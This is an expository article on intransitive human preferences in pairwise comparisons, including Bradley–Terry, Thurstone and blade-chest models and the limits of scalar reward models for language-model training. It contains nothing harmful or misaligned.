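# Intransitive human preferences in pairwise comparisons: models that allow cycles, and the consequences for scalar reward models

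## Pairwise comparisons, scores and cycles

A pairwise comparison is a judgement or contest that picks a winner from two items, as when a taster chooses between two soft drinks or one chess player beats another. Statisticians usually summarise many such results by giving each item a single score and expecting the item with the higher score to win more often. Rock, paper, scissors is the simplest case where this fails. Rock beats scissors and scissors beats paper, so rock would need a higher score than paper, but paper beats rock. People's pairwise choices sometimes form the same kind of cycle, yet the usual way of training language models on human preferences relies on a single score for each response.

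### Why judgements come in pairs

Researchers use pairwise comparisons mostly when they have no natural scale to measure on, and Bradley (1982) recommends them for such experiments in *Paired Comparisons*. He came to the method through food tasting, where judging only a few samples at a time is easier and tires the senses less. According to *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (Cattelan, 2012), people also find it easier to compare two objects than to rank a long list, and a comparison can separate two objects that would both be marked "like" on a questionnaire. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives much the same reason for using comparisons to train language models: they are often easier and more reliable than asking for a numerical grade.

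A drawback of comparisons is that they have no zero point. Two people can give identical answers to every pair even if one likes all the items and the other dislikes them all. A researcher also cannot merge two studies of drinks unless at least one drink appears in both.

Cattelan's running example is a survey in which 303 students at the Vienna University of Economics compared six universities, in fifteen pairs, as places to spend a semester abroad. Between London and Paris, 186 students chose London, 91 chose Paris and 26 had no preference.

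### The Bradley–Terry model

The Bradley–Terry model gives each item i a score γᵢ and makes the probability of a win depend only on the difference between two scores:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(γᵢ − γⱼ)))

Two items with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring item a 73% chance, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. Adding the same constant to every score changes no probability, so analysts choose a zero point by setting one item's score to zero or making the scores sum to zero.

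Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the model in 1952 in a slightly different form. They gave each item a positive strength πᵢ, which is exp(γᵢ) in the notation above, and set the probability that i is preferred to j to πᵢ/(πᵢ + πⱼ). Ernst Zermelo had already used the same formula for chess players in the late 1920s. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) collects many arguments that lead to it. One of the oldest requires odds to multiply along a chain. If A is a 2-to-1 favourite against B, and B is a 3-to-1 favourite against C, then A must be a 6-to-1 favourite against C. Only the Bradley–Terry formula satisfies this for every triple.

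In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Louis Thurstone derived nearly the same model from a theory of perception, with a normal curve in place of the logistic one. He supposed that a person's impression of an item, such as a handwriting specimen, varies from one occasion to the next, and he defined the scale so that these impressions follow a normal curve. The person prefers whichever item makes the better impression at that moment. In the simplest version, impressions of all items vary equally and independently, and the probability that the person prefers i to j is Φ((γᵢ − γⱼ)/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve and the scores are measured in standard deviations of the impressions.

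Hamilton and colleagues report that the two models usually give very similar fits, so the choice between them hardly matters in practice. Cattelan fits Thurstone's model to the Vienna data, with the √2 absorbed into the scores, and gets 0.98 for London and 0.56 for Paris. These scores imply a 66% chance that a student prefers London to Paris, which matches the share in the raw data if each "no preference" counts as half a vote for each city.

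### The matchup matrix

It helps to put all the pairs into one table. The matchup matrix M has one row and one column for each item, and its entry M(i,j) is the log-odds that i beats j:

M(i,j) = log [ P(i beats j) / P(j beats i) ]

The entry M(i,j) is positive if i is more likely to be preferred, negative if j is, and zero if they are equally likely. Swapping i and j inverts the fraction, which flips the sign of its logarithm. The matrix is therefore skew-symmetric, meaning that M(j,i) = −M(i,j), with zeros on the diagonal. Every model of pairwise comparisons without ties must have this property, whether or not it uses scores, because the probabilities of preferring i and preferring j must add up to one.

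Strict rock, paper, scissors would fill the table with infinities. If each favourite wins only nine times in ten, the log-odds are log 9, or about 2.2:

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0 | −2.2 | 2.2 |
| **Paper** | 2.2 | 0 | −2.2 |
| **Scissors** | −2.2 | 2.2 | 0 |

Under the Bradley–Terry model, one list of scores determines the whole table, since M(i,j) = γᵢ − γⱼ. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) counts n(n − 1)/2 free probabilities for n items but only n − 1 free scores, so the model describes the 4,950 probabilities for a hundred items with 99 numbers.

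### Majority cycles

A majority cycle is a set of three or more items in which each item beats the next, and the last beats the first, with probability above one half. No score model can contain one. If items 1, 2, …, k formed a majority cycle, the differences γ₁ − γ₂, γ₂ − γ₃, …, γₖ − γ₁ would all be positive. But each score appears in that list once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the differences sum to zero, which is a contradiction.

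The argument does not depend on the logistic curve, so it also applies to Thurstone's model and any other in which the item with the higher score is the favourite. In the softened rock, paper, scissors table, the entries for rock against scissors, scissors against paper and paper against rock sum to 6.6.

*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) states that exact Bradley–Terry scores exist if and only if the log-odds sum to zero around every cycle. When M covers every pair, we can construct the scores by setting γ₁ = 0 and γᵢ = M(i,1) for every other item i. Since the log-odds sum to zero around the cycle through i, j and 1, M(i,j) must equal γᵢ − γⱼ.

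This condition is stricter than the absence of majority cycles. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each with probability 0.6. There is no majority cycle, but the log-odds along the loop from A to B to C and back to A sum to about 0.4, not zero. Under the model, A would have to beat C 69% of the time.

A majority cycle is also defined by probabilities, so a single circle of answers does not establish one. If a judge compares three equally good items by tossing a coin for each pair, two of the eight equally likely sets of answers are circular, one in each direction. A quarter of such judges will therefore seem to have circular preferences, even though every choice probability is one half and there is no majority cycle.

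The Vienna students' fifteen majorities contain no cycle either. The order is London, Paris, St. Gallen, Barcelona, Milan, Stockholm, and each university beats all those after it. Cattelan's fitted scores put Barcelona slightly above St. Gallen (0.333 to 0.325), although St. Gallen won their direct comparison by 144 to 134. The gap is far smaller than its standard error, so it is little reason to rank Barcelona higher. But it shows that a score, which has to fit the results against all opponents at once, can disagree with a particular head-to-head result even where there is no cycle.

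### Grades of stochastic transitivity

Psychologists and economists have a family of conditions, known as stochastic transitivity, for how orderly a set of probabilities is. Suppose A beats B and B beats C, each with probability at least one half. The conditions differ in what they then demand of A against C:

- Weak stochastic transitivity: A beats C with probability at least one half.
- Moderate stochastic transitivity: A beats C at least as often as in the closer of the other two contests.
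- Strong stochastic transitivity: A beats C at least as often as in the more lopsided of the other two contests.

One triple is enough to separate them. Let A beat B with probability 0.7 and B beat C with probability 0.8, and vary the remaining contest:

| P(A beats C) | What holds |
|---|---|
| 0.40 | None of the conditions: C beats A 60% of the time, a majority cycle |
| 0.60 | Weak only |
| 0.75 | Weak and moderate |
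| 0.85 | Weak, moderate and strong, but not the Bradley–Terry model |
| 0.903 | All three conditions and the Bradley–Terry model |

The last figure comes from multiplying the odds, 7/3 × 4 = 28/3. Thurstone's model would give 0.914.

Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa (2026) point out in *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* that weak stochastic transitivity holds exactly when some overall ranking, possibly with ties, agrees with every majority. It therefore rules out majority cycles. The converse can fail when there are ties. If A and B are exactly even, B beats C, and C beats A, then weak transitivity fails, but the triple is not a strict majority cycle because A and B are tied.

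Strong stochastic transitivity can be stated more intuitively as the existence of a ranking in which a higher item does at least as well as a lower one against any third item. *To stay discovered* (2018) includes a proof that the two forms are equivalent because its authors could not find a published one. *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020) sets out how the modeling assumptions nest. The Bradley–Terry and Thurstone models are both score models, and all score models satisfy strong transitivity. Strong transitivity implies moderate transitivity, which implies weak transitivity, and the broadest class has no restriction at all.

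Some pairwise probabilities satisfy strong transitivity but fit no score model. *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) gives an example with four cars that travel 20, 18, 12 and 6 kilometres per litre and whose comfort falls in the same order. A buyer always takes the more economical car if it is ahead by at least 10 kilometres per litre, and otherwise chooses by comfort, with some randomness. Car 1 then beats car 2 with probability 6/8, and car 3 beats car 4 with probability 5/8. In any score model, the score gap between cars 1 and 2 must therefore be larger than the gap between cars 3 and 4. Adding the gap between cars 2 and 3 to both shows that the gap between cars 1 and 3 must also be larger than the gap between cars 2 and 4. But car 1 beats car 3 with probability 7/8, while car 2 always beats car 4. No set of scores can reproduce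 these probabilities, whatever the curve, even though the ranking of the four cars is undisputed.

A bad fit of the Bradley–Terry model is not enough to show that preferences contain cycles, because the model's logistic curve may be wrong even when preferences are transitive. Shah and colleagues quote a 1997 analysis of choice data that rejected all the standard score formulas it tried but found that strong stochastic transitivity usually held.

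### The likelihood of comparison counts

Comparison data reduce to records of the form (i, j, wᵢⱼ, wⱼᵢ), where wᵢⱼ is the number of times i beat j and wⱼᵢ the number of times j beat i. Write σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)) for the logistic function. If the comparisons are independent, the log-likelihood of the data, apart from a constant, is

ℓ(M) = Σ [ wᵢⱼ log σ(M(i,j)) + wⱼᵢ log σ(−M(i,j)) ]

with one term for each pair. To fit the Bradley–Terry model, an analyst substitutes γᵢ − γⱼ for M(i,j) and looks for the scores that make ℓ as large as possible. This is a logistic regression. Models that allow cycles can use the same ℓ with a different formula for M.

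Bradley works through a taste test of four versions of a product, with 372 comparisons in all. Version 2 beat version 1 in 112 of 140 comparisons (80%), and the fitted model gives it an 83% chance of winning. Nobody compared versions 3 and 4 with each other, but the model gives version 3 about a 62% chance of beating version 4, based on how each did against versions 1 and 2.

Bradley checks the fit by comparing the model's likelihood with that of a model with unrestricted probabilities. Twice the difference in log-likelihood is 2.02 on two degrees of freedom, which gives no reason to doubt the model. He writes that in his long experience of food and consumer tests, the model usually fitted well. When it did not, one or more of the products often had a characteristic that the others lacked, which may have influenced the comparisons involving those products.

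At the best-fitting scores, each item's expected number of wins under the model equals its actual number. For a given set of pairings, the scores therefore depend on the data only through each item's total wins. Hamilton and colleagues show that reversing a cycle of three results (one win of A over B, one of B over C and one of C over A) leaves every item's total unchanged, so the fitted scores stay the same.

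The best-fitting scores can also be infinite. If an item wins all its comparisons, raising its score always increases the likelihood. The best-fitting scores are finite only if, for every way of dividing the items into two groups, each group has at least one win over the other.

### Scalar reward models

A scalar reward model is the Bradley–Terry model with a neural network supplying the score. Developers collect pairs of responses to the same prompt, together with a person's choice between them, and train a network r that takes a prompt x and a response y and outputs one number, r(x,y). The probability that y beats another response y′ is σ(r(x,y) − r(x,y′)), and training minimises the average of −log σ(r(x,winner) − r(x,loser)), the negative of the log-likelihood above averaged over comparisons. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) calls this the default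 objective for reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a language model learns to produce responses that get a high reward. In a typical case, described in *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), the developers added a linear layer to a language model with 72 billion parameters to produce the score, then trained it on human preferences for a single pass through the data. Unlike a plain list of scores, the network can score prompts and responses that nobody has compared, as Fang and colleagues note. The scores are still relative, because adding the same amount to every response to a prompt changes no probability, and *From Approximation to Emergence* warns against reading the raw number as an absolute measure of value. Even a larger network cannot represent a cycle, because it outputs three numbers for three responses to one prompt, and their differences sum to zero round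 the loop.

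## How cycles arise in human judgement

Cycles in comparison data can arise in four ways. One person may compare items on several attributes and weight those attributes differently from pair to pair. A group may contain people whose rankings are each consistent but conflict with one another. The items themselves may beat each other in a circle, as styles of play do in some games. Or a small sample may produce a cycle by chance when the underlying probabilities contain none.

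Collecting more data removes only the cycles caused by noise. Cycles caused by disagreement between people disappear when an analyst looks at each person's answers separately. Cycles in one person's settled preferences, or in the items themselves, remain after both steps.

### One person, several attributes

Suppose someone is choosing between three flats and scores each flat from 1 to 3 on size, on location and on price, with a lower price scoring higher.

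| Flat | Size | Location | Price | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 |

A person comparing three flats two at a time chooses whichever is better on most attributes. They choose A over B for its size and location, B over C for its size and price, and C over A for its location and price, which forms a cycle. If they instead gave each flat three points for ranking first on an attribute, two for second and one for third, every flat would total six and the three would tie.

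Having several attributes is not enough to cause a cycle. Doubling the points for size breaks the tie and gives the order A, B, C, with totals of 9, 8 and 7. Other weights may give another order, but a flat's total does not depend on which flat it is compared with, so totals cannot form a cycle. Counting the attributes on which each flat is better can produce a cycle because the value of a point changes from pair to pair. Flat A is two points behind B on price, which counts only as much as its one-point lead on size. It is only one point behind C on price, but that counts as much as the two-point gap with B.

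The psychologist Amos Tversky proposed a model that covers both ways of choosing. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, compared options attribute by attribute and let the effect of a difference depend on its size. A simplified version for the flats is

v(x,y) = φ(x₁ − y₁) + φ(x₂ − y₂) + φ(x₃ − y₃)

where φ(−d) = −φ(d), and the person prefers x to y if v(x,y) is positive. In each of the comparisons A–B, B–C and C–A, the first flat leads by one point on two attributes and trails by two points on the third. So v = 2φ(1) − φ(2) every time. If φ is proportional to the difference, this is zero and the flats tie. If a two-point difference counts for less than twice a one-point difference, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. If it counts for more than twice as much, all three preferences reverse and the cycle runs the other way.

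The function v is skew-symmetric, like the matchup matrix M, and reduces to a difference of scores only in special cases. *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2024) lists several economic theories that each correspond to a particular choice of v. One is regret theory, in which the value of choosing an option depends partly on what the person would miss by giving up the other.

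### A group of consistent people

The Marquis de Condorcet found in the eighteenth century that majority votes can cycle even if no voter's preferences do. The smallest example has three voters:

| Voter | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Voters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, voters 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and voters 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Each majority is two thirds.

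The three rankings need not be equally common to produce a cycle. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) analyses this case for annotators whose comparisons train a language model. If the rankings have shares α₁, α₂ and α₃, then A beats B with probability 1 − α₂, B beats C with probability 1 − α₃, and C beats A with probability 1 − α₁. The majorities form a cycle whenever every share is below one half. With shares of 45%, 30% and 25%, for example, the majorities are 70%, 75% and 55%. If more than half the annotators hold one ranking, the majorities match that ranking.

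How often majority voting produces a cycle depends on how varied people's rankings are. If each voter independently picks one of the six possible rankings of three candidates at random, the chance of a cycle approaches about 8.8% as the electorate grows. Koehler and Mossel (2020), in *A Phase Transition in Arrow's Theorem*, trace this figure to a 1952 calculation by Georges-Théodule Guilbaud. They also show that cycles become rarer as voters' tendency to agree with one another strengthens, and that above a critical strength the probability of a cycle shrinks exponentially with the number of voters. Real voters' rankings are usually less evenly divided than random ones, but cycles do occur. Koehler and Mossel mention one among Danish voters choosing between three candidates for prime minister.

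One person's choices can add up to a majority cycle, like those of Condorcet's group, even if the person's preferences are consistent on every occasion. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, imagine a student who offers his adviser a choice of two meeting places three times a week. Over 30 offers of each pair, she picks the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre 20 times each. She always picks the place nearest to where she has just taught. She teaches on Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays, in a different building each day, and the three buildings give the same three rankings as Condorcet's voters.

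### The triangle inequality and the two-thirds limit

Consistent rankings can produce only a limited amount of cycling. A ranking can place a above b, b above c, or c above a, but it cannot do all three. At most two of the three statements are true in any ranking, so their probabilities in any mixture of rankings add up to at most two:

P(a,b) + P(b,c) + P(c,a) ≤ 2

Here P(a,b) is the probability that a randomly drawn judge prefers a to b. If ties are not allowed, P(c,a) = 1 − P(a,c), and the same condition becomes

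P(a,b) + P(b,c) − P(a,c) ≤ 1

By the triangle inequality, the three probabilities in a cycle can sum to at most 2. In a symmetric cycle they are equal, so each is at most 2/3, a limit that Condorcet's voters reach. An uneven cycle can have one larger majority, such as 85% with 60% and 55%, but its weakest majority cannot exceed 2/3. The same argument allows majorities of up to 3/4 in a symmetric cycle of four items, because a ranking can satisfy three of the four links.

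If the three win rates around a cycle sum to more than 2, some of the judges must themselves be intransitive. The sum is at most 3 for a judge with circular preferences and at most 2 for a consistent judge, so if a fraction q of the judges are circular, the sum for the pooled judgements is at most 2 + q. The softened rock, paper, scissors table, in which each favourite wins nine times in ten, has a sum of 2.7, so at least 70% of the judges would have to be circular. A symmetric cycle in which each favourite wins 70% of the time has a sum of 2.1 and requires at least 10%.

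This conclusion holds only if the same mix of people judges every pair. If a different group judges each pair, people with consistent preferences can produce a cycle of any strength, because each group may happen to favour the item that continues the cycle.

Mistakes can also push the sum over the limit when a person's preferences are consistent. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues adapt an example from Michael Birnbaum in which a person always ranks x above y above z but sometimes chooses wrongly. The person errs 5% of the time between x and y, 5% between y and z, and 25% between x and z. The probabilities of choosing x over y, y over z, and z over x are therefore 0.95, 0.95 and 0.25, which add up to 2.15. This exceeds the limit, but there is no majority cycle, because the person still chooses x over z three times in four. If people err less than half the time on each pair, and equally often whichever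 ranking they hold, errors pull every probability towards one half. Such errors can weaken the majorities in a cycle but cannot push a full majority cycle over the limit.

Moderate and strong stochastic transitivity both guarantee the triangle inequality, but weak stochastic transitivity neither implies it nor follows from it. The adviser satisfies the inequality but violates weak stochastic transitivity. Regenwetter and colleagues contrast her with a second adviser, who chooses A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time and A over C 70% of the time. His majority choices are transitive, but 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 is 1.1, which exceeds the inequality's limit of 1, so no mixture of rankings could have produced them. Any mixture that matched his first two rates would rank A above B and B above C at least 80% of the time, and would therefore rank A above C at least 80% of the time.

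A cycle within the limit can still come from a single judge whose own preferences are circular. Someone who firmly prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, but answers wrongly a third of the time, will choose the favourite in each pair two thirds of the time. Condorcet's three voters produce the same probabilities, so collecting more answers of the same kind cannot distinguish the two cases.

### Matchups between styles of play

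In a matchup the items are opponents, and a cycle need not involve anyone's preferences. In a strategy game, an early attack may defeat a player who invests in growth, growth may overwhelm a player who builds defences, and defences may hold off the early attack. This cycle would appear even in a perfect record of the results. The two-thirds limit does not apply either, because no hidden ranking determines the results. In strict rock, paper, scissors, each winning probability around the cycle is one, so the three add up to three.

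Formally, this resembles the case of the flats more than that of the voters. The value of a strong defence depends on whether the opponent attacks, just as the value of a point on price depended on the competing flat. Soft drinks do not act on each other, so a lasting cycle in a taste test has to come from the tasters or from the way they compare the drinks.

### Noise in small samples

Even repeated choices can produce a false cycle if the items are nearly equal. Suppose A is slightly better than B and B slightly better than C, and in each of the three pairs the better item wins 55% of the time. The observed majorities form a cycle about 22% of the time after 21 comparisons of each pair, about 7% after 201, and less than 0.1% after 1,001. If all three items are exactly equal, the chance of a cycle is 25% for any odd number of comparisons per pair, the same as for the coin-tossing judges.

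The number of circular triples in a set of answers is also a poor measure of how inconsistent a person is. Regenwetter and colleagues take a consistent ranking of 102 items and reverse the answer for one pair. This creates one circular triple if the two items were two places apart and 100 if they were the first and the last, although in both cases changing one answer would make the ranking consistent again.

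### Tversky's gambles

Economists and psychologists have looked for real cycles in individual choices since at least the 1950s. In *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, May (1954) concluded from experiments and theoretical arguments that utility theory could not describe many people's economic preferences even approximately. His study is one of many that counted circular answers, usually from people who had judged each pair once. Researchers cannot use such counts to distinguish a stable circular preference from a careless answer.

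Tversky dealt with this by asking the same person about the same pair many times. He used five gambles, each with a chance of winning a sum of money and otherwise nothing. The chance of winning rose in small steps as the prize fell. Regenwetter and colleagues later converted the prizes to 2007 dollars:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $28.00 | $8.17 |
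| b | 8/24 | $26.60 | $8.87 |
| c | 9/24 | $25.20 | $9.45 |
| d | 10/24 | $23.80 | $9.92 |
| e | 11/24 | $22.40 | $10.27 |

The design can produce cyclic choices. Neighbouring gambles differ in their chance of winning by only 1/24, which is easy to ignore, so a person may go by the prize and choose a over b, b over c, c over d and d over e. The difference between a and e is 4/24, which is too large to ignore, so the same person may choose e over a.

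Tversky screened 18 volunteers and kept the eight who seemed most likely to choose intransitively. Each faced ten pairs of gambles 20 times per pair, with other gambles in between to make earlier answers harder to remember. He treated a gamble as preferred if the person chose it more than half the time. He concluded that he could produce consistent and predictable intransitivity under the right conditions.

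In 1985 Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne reanalysed Tversky's data and found that only one of the violations of weak stochastic transitivity he had reported was statistically significant. A 2005 Bayesian analysis by Jay Myung and colleagues supported Tversky's conclusion, although the models it compared did not include mixtures of rankings.

Regenwetter and colleagues tested Tversky's data against such mixtures. For up to five items, a set of choice probabilities fits some mixture of rankings exactly when it satisfies all the triangle inequalities, so they could test the whole hypothesis at once. Six of the eight people had choice frequencies that broke at least one inequality, but only one person's violations were statistically significant. Another person's frequencies broke six of the 20 inequalities, but by margins small enough that sampling error could reasonably explain them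 (p = 0.34). Since Tversky had picked these eight people for their apparent tendency to cycle, a single significant case is weak evidence about people in general.

They then repeated the experiment with 18 students and no screening. The students chose between gambles from three sets of five: the updated Tversky gambles, gambles that all had an average payout of $8.80, and gambles with prizes such as sandwiches and film rentals. Each student chose 20 times between the gambles in every pair within a set, and made 818 choices in total, including practice rounds and fillers.

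| Gambles | Students who broke an inequality | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Tversky's, updated | 4 of 18 | 1 |
| Equal average payout | 8 of 18 | 1 |
| Non-cash prizes | 6 of 18 | 0 |

Both significant results came from the same student. Across the 54 combinations of student and gamble set, we would expect a test at the 5% level to give two or three false positives. Regenwetter and colleagues also examined 107 datasets pooled over participants, some of them from studies designed to find cycles. Twelve violated the inequalities, four of them significantly. The inequalities test whether data fit a mixture of transitive rankings, so the pooled data may still contain majority cycles of the kind Condorcet described.

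Animal data were less tidy. In a study of grey jays, four of the 12 birds violated the inequalities significantly.

### Cycles that reappear

Researchers disagree about whether Tversky's effect has disappeared. Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, reviewed six replications of his task and fitted a simplified version of his attribute-by-attribute model to each participant's choices. The model fitted most participants' choices very well, and many people violated weak stochastic transitivity in the way it predicted. *Risky decision making* (2016) counts three recent attempts to replicate Tversky's study as failures and finds that few of the people tested followed the pattern. Part of the disagreement is over what to count, because someone can violate weak stochastic transitivity without ever having a circular preference, as in the example of the adviser's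 meetings.

Other researchers designed new choices to make cycles more likely. Butler and Pogrebna (2016), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, started from a paradox in probability theory. Consider three lotteries, each with three equally likely prizes:

- Lottery A pays 2, 4 or 9.
- Lottery B pays 1, 6 or 8.
- Lottery C pays 3, 5 or 7.

All three lotteries pay 5 on average. If two are drawn independently, A pays more than B in five of the nine possible combinations, B pays more than C in five, and C pays more than A in five. Someone who always takes the lottery more likely to pay the larger sum will therefore choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. Butler and Pogrebna built pairs of lotteries this way and found that a cycle could be the most common pattern of preference, even after they considered transitive explanations with random variation. Birnbaum replied in 2020 that a mixture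 of transitive preferences with occasional errors could explain the same choices.

### Evidence from response times

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues tried to determine whether noise causes most cycles by looking at how long people take to choose, as well as the choices themselves. People answer easy questions faster and more accurately than hard ones, so mistakes tend to be slow. If noise caused most cycles, a typical cycle should include at least one slow choice.

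Their test compares the two possible answers at every time limit. If a person has chosen x over y more often than y over x among all answers given within one second, within two seconds, and within every other limit, the test concludes that the person prefers x. In symbols, the condition is

P(x,y) · F(x,y)(t) ≥ P(y,x) · F(y,x)(t) for every t

where F(x,y)(t) is the share of the x choices that took no longer than t.

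Each time a person compares x and y, they feel some momentary strength of preference s, which is positive if x seems better and negative if y does. Noise makes s vary around the true strength v(x,y), and the further s is from zero, the faster the person answers. Choosing x within a given time therefore means that s is above some threshold, and choosing y within that time means that s is below minus that threshold. If the first is at least as likely as the second for every threshold, then the average of s, which is v(x,y), cannot be negative.

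If the assumptions hold, a mixture of rankings cannot produce a misleading result on this test. Suppose the person's tastes change from day to day, but each option has a definite utility on any given day. Each day, the utility differences around any loop sum to zero, so their averages across days also sum to zero and cannot all be positive.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues applied the test to two existing experiments on lotteries. In one, 60 people made 960 choices each. In the other, 30 people chose between each pair of five lotteries 20 times. The test could determine every preference in only about 21% of the loops of lotteries in the first experiment and 54% in the second. Of these loops, an average of 19% per person were intransitive in the first experiment and 14% in the second. Individual rates ranged from 2% to 40% in the first experiment and from 0% to 50% in the second.

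One participant in the second experiment chose a 41% chance of $400 over a 38% chance of $425 in 65% of trials, and chose the 38% chance of $425 over a 35% chance of $450 in 90% of trials, but chose the 35% chance of $450 over the 41% chance of $400 in 60% of trials. The test found a real preference in each of these comparisons. The typical pattern in both experiments was to give up a little money for slightly better odds several times, then accept much worse odds for a larger prize. This cycle runs in the opposite direction from the one Tversky's gambles were meant to produce, so it supports the existence of cycles better than it supports his original explanation.

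Alós-Ferrer and colleagues overstate their evidence when they call it conclusive. The proof treats the choice probabilities and response times as known, but 60% of 20 trials is only 12 choices, and a fair coin lands heads at least 12 times in 20 about a quarter of the time. The test also assumes that speed depends only on the strength of the preference, so it could give a wrong result for someone who habitually picks the larger prize faster without really preferring it. The results are still hard to dismiss, because many of the apparent cycles contained no slow choices. When the researchers counted a choice as slow if it took longer than that person's median, 54% of the violations of weak stochastic transitivity in the first experiment and 90% in the second contained no slow choice.

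### The dispute over individuals

The case for consistent individuals is that a simple hypothesis explains almost all the data. It holds that people choose according to a ranking but sometimes change their minds about the ranking, so their choices should vary as a mixture of rankings predicts. Regenwetter and colleagues point out that this hypothesis is more restrictive than it may seem, since the triangle inequalities exclude more of the possible choice probabilities than weak stochastic transitivity does. Their test was also reasonably sensitive, rejecting the mixture about 77% of the time in simulations with 1,000 randomly chosen sets of choice probabilities that broke the inequalities.

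But those simulations included only alternatives outside the limit. The test would miss a person with circular preferences and a high error rate, however much data it had, because that person falls inside the limit. Regenwetter and colleagues accept that a mixture of intransitive preferences might also fit their results. They prefer the transitive account because it is simpler, which is a reasonable default but does not show that circular preferences are absent.

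Researchers also disagree about what varies from one choice to the next. Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, objects to drawing a new ranking from the mixture for every choice. He and others have developed models in which a person keeps the same true preferences throughout a session but makes errors, more often on some pairs than on others. Experimenters can estimate the error rates by asking each question more than once in a session. Under this approach, testing the triangle inequality does not settle whether preferences are circular. Without limits on the error rates, these models could explain any pattern of choices. One study from 1993 found no support for intransitive preferences, but only by allowing error rates above 25%.

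*Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery, Luckman and colleagues, 2024) continues this argument by comparing explanations in which a strength on one attribute can make up for a weakness on another with explanations in which it cannot. On current evidence, some people probably have circular preferences over carefully designed gambles, but these cycles are not common or strong enough to assume that they occur in ordinary choices. Cycles in group preferences are much less disputed, because a majority cycle can arise when people have different rankings, even if each person's ranking is consistent.

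Almost all experiments on intransitive preferences force people to choose, so someone who has no preference must answer at random, and random answers most easily produce false cycles. Regenwetter and colleagues therefore recommend letting people say that they have no preference. When Regenwetter and Davis-Stober tried this with five options, a mixture of transitive rankings with ties fitted the answers.

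## The blade-chest model: two vectors for each item

A model needs more than one number per item to reproduce a majority cycle. Shuo Chen and Thorsten Joachims introduced the blade-chest model in 2016. It gives each item two lists of numbers, one for how it attacks and one for where it is vulnerable. An earlier model gave each item a position on a map.

### Items on a map

In 2005 the statisticians David Causeur and François Husson replaced the single Bradley–Terry score with two coordinates, so that each item becomes a point on a plane. The further apart two points lie, the more lopsided the contest between them. Makhijani and Ugander (2018), in *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons*, give a formula that amounts to

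M(i,j) = sᵢⱼ |λᵢ − λⱼ|

where λᵢ is the position of item i, the bars stand for distance, and sᵢⱼ is +1 if i won most of its comparisons with j and −1 if it lost most of them. Sliding or turning the whole map changes no distance. Causeur and Husson therefore pin the map down by making each coordinate sum to zero over the items, and the products of the two coordinates sum to zero as well. They find the positions with the Newton–Raphson method, which improves a guess step by step using the slope and curvature of the likelihood.

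Rock, paper and scissors sit at the corners of an equilateral triangle with sides of 2.2, the log-odds of a 90% chance of winning. The signs determine the direction of the cycle. If all the points lie on one line and the signs follow their order, the model reduces to Bradley–Terry.

The model's weakness is that it copies the signs from the data. A hundred items have 200 coordinates but 4,950 signs, one for each pair. This may be why *Modeling Intransitivity in Pairwise Comparisons with Application to Baseball Data* (2023) puts the number of parameters on the order of n², while Makhijani and Ugander count only 2n + 3. Copying the signs also preserves sampling noise. In the Vienna survey, the model would make St. Gallen the favourite over Barcelona because of a narrow majority that chance could easily have reversed. The model cannot predict a favourite between two items that nobody has compared,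 because there is no sign to copy.

Using distances also restricts which preferences the model can fit. If A and B are evenly matched, they sit at the same point, so A's contest with any other item must be as lopsided as B's. At most three points on a plane can all be the same distance apart, so the map cannot fit four items if the favourite wins 90% of the time in every pair. Adding dimensions relaxes the second restriction, and Cattelan mentions a multidimensional extension that Usami published in 2010.

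### A duel with swords

Chen and Joachims pictured a contest as a duel. Each fighter has a blade and an exposed chest, and the advantage goes to the fighter whose blade is closer to the other's chest. In the model, the blade and the chest of each item are vectors of d numbers, and each item also has an ordinary strength γ. The distance form of the model follows the picture directly:

M(a,b) = |b_blade − a_chest|² − |a_blade − b_chest|² + γa − γb

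The inner-product form replaces distances with products:

M(a,b) = a_blade·b_chest − b_blade·a_chest + γa − γb

The dot means that we multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add the results. In both forms, γa − γb is the strength term and the rest is the interaction term. Swapping a and b reverses the sign of every difference, so M is skew-symmetric for any choice of vectors. If all the blades and chests are zero, only the strengths remain, and the model is Bradley–Terry.

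The two forms look different, but multiplying out the squares in the distance form turns its interaction term into

2(a_blade·b_chest − b_blade·a_chest) + (|a_chest|² − |a_blade|²) − (|b_chest|² − |b_blade|²)

The last two brackets each depend on a single item, so the strengths can absorb them. With strengths included, the two forms can therefore represent exactly the same matchup matrices for any given d. They may still give different results if, for instance, an analyst penalises large parameter values during fitting.

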